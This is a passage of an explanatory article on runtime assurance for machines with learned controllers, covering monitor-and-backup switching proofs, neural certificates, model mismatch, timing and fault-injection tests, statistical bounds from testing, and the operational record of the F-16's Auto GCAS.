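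1. At the start, the system is safe, and either the monitor's check passes or the backup could safely take over.
2. While the main controller runs, the system stays safe until the next check, and if that check fails, the backup can still take over safely.
3. Once the backup has taken over, it keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

Designers only have to prove these conditions for their own machine. The main controller can be a black box, as long as they know limits on what it can make the machine do, such as a top speed. If the main controller is to regain control, they must also prove that the monitor's check passes again by the time the backup hands over.

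The proof allows for the time between checks. Suppose one drone follows another and must stay at least 10 metres behind. Both fly at 5 to 15 metres per second, the follower can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks the gap every half second. In the worst case, the follower is 10 metres per second faster than the leader. It gains 5 metres before the next check and another 10 while it brakes, so the monitor can leave the main controller in charge only if the gap is more than 25 metres.

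With the same numbers, the formula printed in the paper gives only about 19.4 metres, too little even if the monitor reacted instantly. The formula either contains a misprint or depends on a further assumption. A theorem prover checks only what somebody has entered into it, so an assessor has to compare the proved formula with the one in the drone's software.

In another of the NASA examples, two drones approach each other head-on in a narrow corridor between buildings, and one moves sideways to let the other pass. With the same speeds, acceleration and checking interval as before, it needs two seconds to move 10 metres to the side. The gap between the drones closes at up to 30 metres per second, so the switch must happen when they are at least 85 metres apart. Every extra tenth of a second between checks adds 3 metres to that distance. Engineers can therefore use a proof to work out how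 often the sensors must take readings. In the example with two drones in a line, Slagel and colleagues discovered such a limit only while working on the proof.

### Checking a learned certificate during operation

The microgrid in the section on process plants used a barrier certificate, a formula that shows whether the backup can still keep the system safe. Engineers can also train a neural network to serve as the certificate, but they must then prove that it is right in every state the system could reach. As with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, every additional variable multiplies the number of points to check.

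*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) avoids this by checking the certificate only for states the system could soon reach. At each observation, a monitor calculates all of these states and verifies the certificate for them. If the check fails, the monitor triggers the fallback before the system reaches them. The monitor does not need access to the main controller.

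For the guarantee to hold, each check must cover the next 2*ε* + *h* seconds and finish within *ε* seconds, where *ε* is the time between the monitor's observations and *h* is the time the fallback needs. One of the two extra intervals passes while the monitor calculates, and the other passes before the next result is ready. If a robot takes one second to stop and the monitor observes it every 0.1 seconds, each check must cover the next 1.2 seconds and finish within 0.1 seconds. If a check takes 0.15 seconds, the guarantee no longer holds, even if the result is correct.

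Henzinger and colleagues report that checking the certificate during operation added little computing overhead in a case study of a satellite approaching another spacecraft. But a robot that checks this way may stop in the middle of an aisle because of an error that the developer would have found before delivery by verifying the whole certificate in advance. Engineers still have to show separately that the fallback itself works.

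### A correct proof with the wrong model

Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee derived from a model is invalid if the real machine deviates significantly from the model. The last NASA example shows how easily this can happen. A small aircraft has to stay within a circular area. When it leaves a smaller circle inside that area, the backup turns it anticlockwise until it faces the centre, then flies it straight back. The ring between the inner circle and the edge of the area must be at least as wide as the distance the aircraft flies between checks plus the diameter of its turn.

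For an aircraft that flies at 30 metres per second, turns with a radius of 100 metres and checks its position every half second, the ring has to be 215 metres wide. The model does not include wind. In the worst case, the turn carries the aircraft 200 metres outwards in about ten seconds. A wind of 10 metres per second could push it another 100 metres in that time, and it would then leave the permitted area even though the proof is correct.

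The warehouse robot's proof can fail in similar ways:

- **Friction.** Suppose the proof assumes braking at 2 metres per second squared, but dust on the floor reduces this to 1.5. If the robot starts to brake from 2 metres per second with a gap of 1.2 metres, it reaches the person at 0.6 metres per second.
- **Sensing.** A scanner near the floor measures the distance to a person's legs. If the person is bending forward, their head may be half a metre closer to the robot than the scanner indicates.
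- **Behaviour.** A proof for people who stand still or walk does not cover somebody who trips and falls towards the robot.

The robot can monitor some of these assumptions. It can measure its deceleration whenever it brakes normally, and if this falls to 1.5 metres per second squared, it can limit its speed to 1.7 metres per second, which keeps the stopping distance at 1 metre. Hobbs and colleagues also suggest checking that each component regularly signals that it is still running and sends plausible data. For example, if the measured distance to a person falls from 5 metres to 1 metre within a tenth of a second, at least one reading is probably wrong, because the person would have had to move at 40 metres per second.

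Such checks detect gradual brake wear well, but they cannot warn of an oil patch the robot has not reached. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda by Xi Zheng and colleagues, notes that some properties cannot be monitored because they depend on hidden physical conditions or future events. Engineers have to cover those properties by adding a safety margin or restricting where the robot may drive.

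### Timing, isolation and injected faults

Measuring a monitor's run time shows only how long it has taken so far, which may be less than its worst-case execution time. Static analysis software calculates an upper limit on the worst case without running the program. It finds the longest path through the code and adds up the slowest possible time for each step. If the monitor processes at most 400 distance readings and each takes no more than 2 microseconds, processing them takes at most 0.8 milliseconds.

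Suppose the time budget allows the monitor 1 millisecond. If static analysis puts an upper limit of 0.8 milliseconds on its running time, the monitor is fast enough, as long as the analysis models the processor correctly. If the limit is 3 milliseconds and the longest measured run took 0.5, nobody knows whether the monitor will always finish in time. The engineers can then simplify the program, move it to a more predictable processor or allow it 3 milliseconds. Large gaps between the limit and the longest measured run are common on multicore processors, because the analysis has to assume that the other cores delay the monitor as much as possible.

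Isolation limits how much the learned model's software can interfere with the monitor and the backup. It is safest to run these two on their own computer. If they have to share one with the neural network, a small program called a hypervisor can divide the computer into partitions, each with its own memory and processor time, so that the network's operating system can crash without stopping the backup.

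The partitions may still share the connection to main memory. A large neural network moves so much data over this connection that it can slow the backup without touching the backup's data. Engineers can measure the slowdown by timing the monitor while another program floods the connection. If the monitor's longest run time rises from 0.5 to 2 milliseconds, the time budget has to allow for at least 2.

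Fault injection means causing faults on purpose to see whether the fallback copes. For the warehouse robot, testers could use a padded dummy and try the following:

| Injected fault | What should happen | Mistake the test could uncover |
|---|---|---|
| Crash the neural network | The backup brakes | The backup waits for a reply from the network |
| Freeze the camera on an old image | The monitor notices and starts the fallback | The monitor only checks that images keep arriving |
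| Cut the power | The brakes clamp shut | One brake needs power to close |
| Restart the main computer during a stop | The robot stays where it is | The robot resumes its old route |

A frozen image can be more dangerous than a blank one because a frozen image of an empty aisle looks normal. Testers also need to vary when each fault occurs, since a crash during the switch to the backup may have different effects from one a second earlier.

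Testers can measure how much time is left by adding delays. With a gap of 3 metres, the robot has to start braking within one second, and its sensing, deciding and switching should take 0.2 seconds, so an extra delay of up to 0.8 seconds should do no harm. If the robot first hits the dummy at an extra delay of 0.6 seconds, either its response takes about 0.2 seconds longer than the analysis assumed or its brakes are weaker. Tests without added delays would miss this mistake because the robot would pass them all.

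### How many successful tests are enough

Suppose a fallback fails with probability *p* each time the robot needs it. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 500 successes without a failure, the fallback's probability of failure, *p*, could still be as high as 0.6%. The same bound applies to AESOP's 500 successful simulated flights, even if real flights were exactly like the simulated ones. If 450 of 500 tests involve a crashed network and only 50 a faulty sensor, *p* for faulty sensors could be as high as 6%.

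For failures per hour, the bound is 3 divided by the number of failure-free hours. To show that the robot's stop has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the minimum for PL d, a company needs about three million hours without such a failure. One robot running day and night would take 342 years to reach that total, and a fleet of 1,000 robots that each run 5,000 hours a year would take a little over seven months. If one failure occurs, the required total rises to about 4.7 million hours.

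A robot can run for hours without an accident even though its stop is broken, because the fault may go unnoticed until somebody steps in front of the robot. Those hours should count as evidence for the stop only if a test afterward confirms that it still works. The tests also have to be independent. A company that repeats the same stop 500 times in one aisle with the same load learns a lot about that stop and little about stops in other aisles or with other loads.

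Simulation can supply millions of tests, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to the simulated world. A million successful stops on a simulated dry floor give an upper bound of three failures per million. If the real floor is too slippery for the robot to stop in time once in 1,000 stops, and the simulation leaves this out, the real failure rate is more than 300 times that bound. Running another million simulations would not reveal the error.

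To check a simulation, engineers can repeat a random sample of its tests with the real robot. If the real stopping distance is within 5% of the simulated one in all of 60 stops, they can be 95% confident that larger deviations occur in no more than about 5% of stops under those conditions. They can then add 5% to every simulated stopping distance, but up to about one stop in 20 may still be longer than that. Simulation is therefore most useful for finding failures and choosing which cases to test on the real machine, and less useful for proving that failures are extremely rare.

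### The record of Auto GCAS

Auto GCAS, the system that keeps F-16s from flying into the ground, has been in service long enough to provide operational evidence. Before it was introduced, according to DefenceTalk, the US Air Force had 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004 in which an F-16 flew into the ground under control, and 24 people died. That is about 2.6 accidents a year.

The Air Force began installing Auto GCAS in September 2014, and the system saved two pilots within four months, according to Air Force Magazine. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, later reported that it had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a more recent count of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations have an interest in reporting a high number, but 10 saves in about six years is plausible given the earlier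 accident rate and the fact that only part of the fleet had the system.

To count a save, someone has to judge that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. Hobbs and colleagues describe a fairly clear case from May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn, and his F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted over the radio three times for him to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. When the pilot is conscious, it is harder to know whether he would have pulled up himself a moment later.

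AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of ground collisions. The saves alone are far too few to confirm this. Even if the system had succeeded in 12 out of 12 emergencies, its true failure rate could be as high as 22%. Showing a rate below 2% from saves alone would take about 150 emergencies without a failure, or nearly 60 years at the old accident rate.

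Flight tests provide many more trials than the saves do. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports about 1,600 automatic recoveries in one test campaign of 141 flight hours. If all had succeeded and been independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.2% per recovery. But that bound would apply to flights that test pilots had planned, over terrain they had chosen. The saves complement the tests because they come from real emergencies.

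Neither AFRL nor Lockheed Martin reports the number of false activations alongside its saves. The developers based their definition of a false activation on a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they felt they had to. They concluded that an automatic recovery would not bother pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, so an assessor should also ask how many hours pilots flew with it on.

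Pilots can also override a recovery, which weakens its protection. NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, quotes Mark Skoog as saying that in earlier flight tests, aircraft lost hundreds of feet of altitude when pilots overrode the system for 0.3 seconds.

The record also has to include crashes that Auto GCAS does not prevent. It does not detect other aircraft, and AFRL attributes about 24% of F-16 losses to mid-air collisions. It also needs satellite positioning and a terrain map, and it stays off if a subsystem it depends on has failed. Two crashes show that such failures can coincide with the moments when a pilot needs help:

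- In December 2020, an F-16 crashed at night in Michigan, killing the pilot. He had lost satellite tracking shortly after take-off and decided to realign the navigation system in flight, according to Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha*.
- In December 2023, an F-16 crashed near Kunsan in South Korea after its navigation unit failed in bad weather and the pilot lost the main flight instruments. Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* describes the investigation's findings.

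Neither crash counts as a failure of Auto GCAS unless the aircraft had the system and it was switched on. But leaving out every case in which a navigation fault had disabled the system would overstate how well pilots were protected.

Taiwan plans to equip all its F-16Vs with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) by the end of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). Lawmakers had pressed for the upgrade after an F-16V disappeared off the coast in January 2026. The air force says a computer failure may have caused that crash. If so, Auto GCAS might not have helped, because it also depends on the aircraft's computers.

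### After an update

The F-16's recovery manoeuvre can stay the same for years, but developers may retrain a robot's neural network every month. Runtime assurance spares them a new proof of switching each time, but some of the other evidence may become outdated:

| Change | Evidence that still holds | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network with the same limits | Proof of switching, brake tests | How often the robot needs the fallback, and the monitor's run time beside the new network |
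| Higher driving speed | Tests of the brakes' holding force | Switching distance, stopping distances and tipping tests |
| New learned detector in the monitor | Brake tests | Missed hazards, false alarms, alarm thresholds and run time |
| New learned fallback | Tests of the independent stop | All tests of the learned fallback |

How often a robot causes harm depends on how often it needs its fallback, as well as how often the fallback fails. Suppose a robot needed its fallback once in 1,000 hours with its old network, and the fallback fails once in 1,000 uses. Harm then occurs about once in a million hours. If the robot needs the fallback once in 100 hours with a new network, harm becomes ten times as frequent, even though the fallback is the same. The company can still count its earlier hours as evidence that the brakes work, but not as evidence of how often the new network makes mistakes.

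*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes describing each component by a contract that states what the component assumes and what its output guarantees. If a new version fulfils the same contract, engineers need to re-examine only that component. The new version's output must keep the same meaning as well as the same data format. For example, a new detector might report the distance to the centre of a person's body instead of the nearest point. The output would still be a number in metres, but every calculation that uses it would be wrong, and the robot would stop about 20 centimetres too close.

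Engineers also need to recheck alarm thresholds, which they usually set from test results, for example by choosing how unusual an image must be to trigger the fallback. The agenda stresses that such thresholds are not formal guarantees. If the lighting in the warehouse changes, a threshold may stop working properly even though the software is the same.

Researchers can already verify some neural networks. In work cited by the agenda, they proved safety properties of a neural controller for emergency braking together with a model of the car. Verifying a general-purpose language or vision model is still far off, partly because nobody can say precisely what correct behaviour would be in every situation. An instruction such as "select a safe landing site" has to become a precise requirement before anyone can prove that a drone meets it.

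The software's description of a scene can also differ from what the sensors recorded. If a vision model leaves out a pedestrian, a planner can prove that a route is safe according to that description, and the vehicle can still hit the pedestrian. The agenda calls for interfaces that pass on how certain each observation is and where it came from, so that later components do not treat a guess as a fact.

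There is also no established way to combine a proof, 500 successful tests and two years of operation into one claim about a whole system. The agenda advises against merging them into a single confidence score, because each depends on different assumptions. For the warehouse robot, a score of 99% would not show whether the remaining doubt concerns the brakes, the scanner or the people in the aisle.
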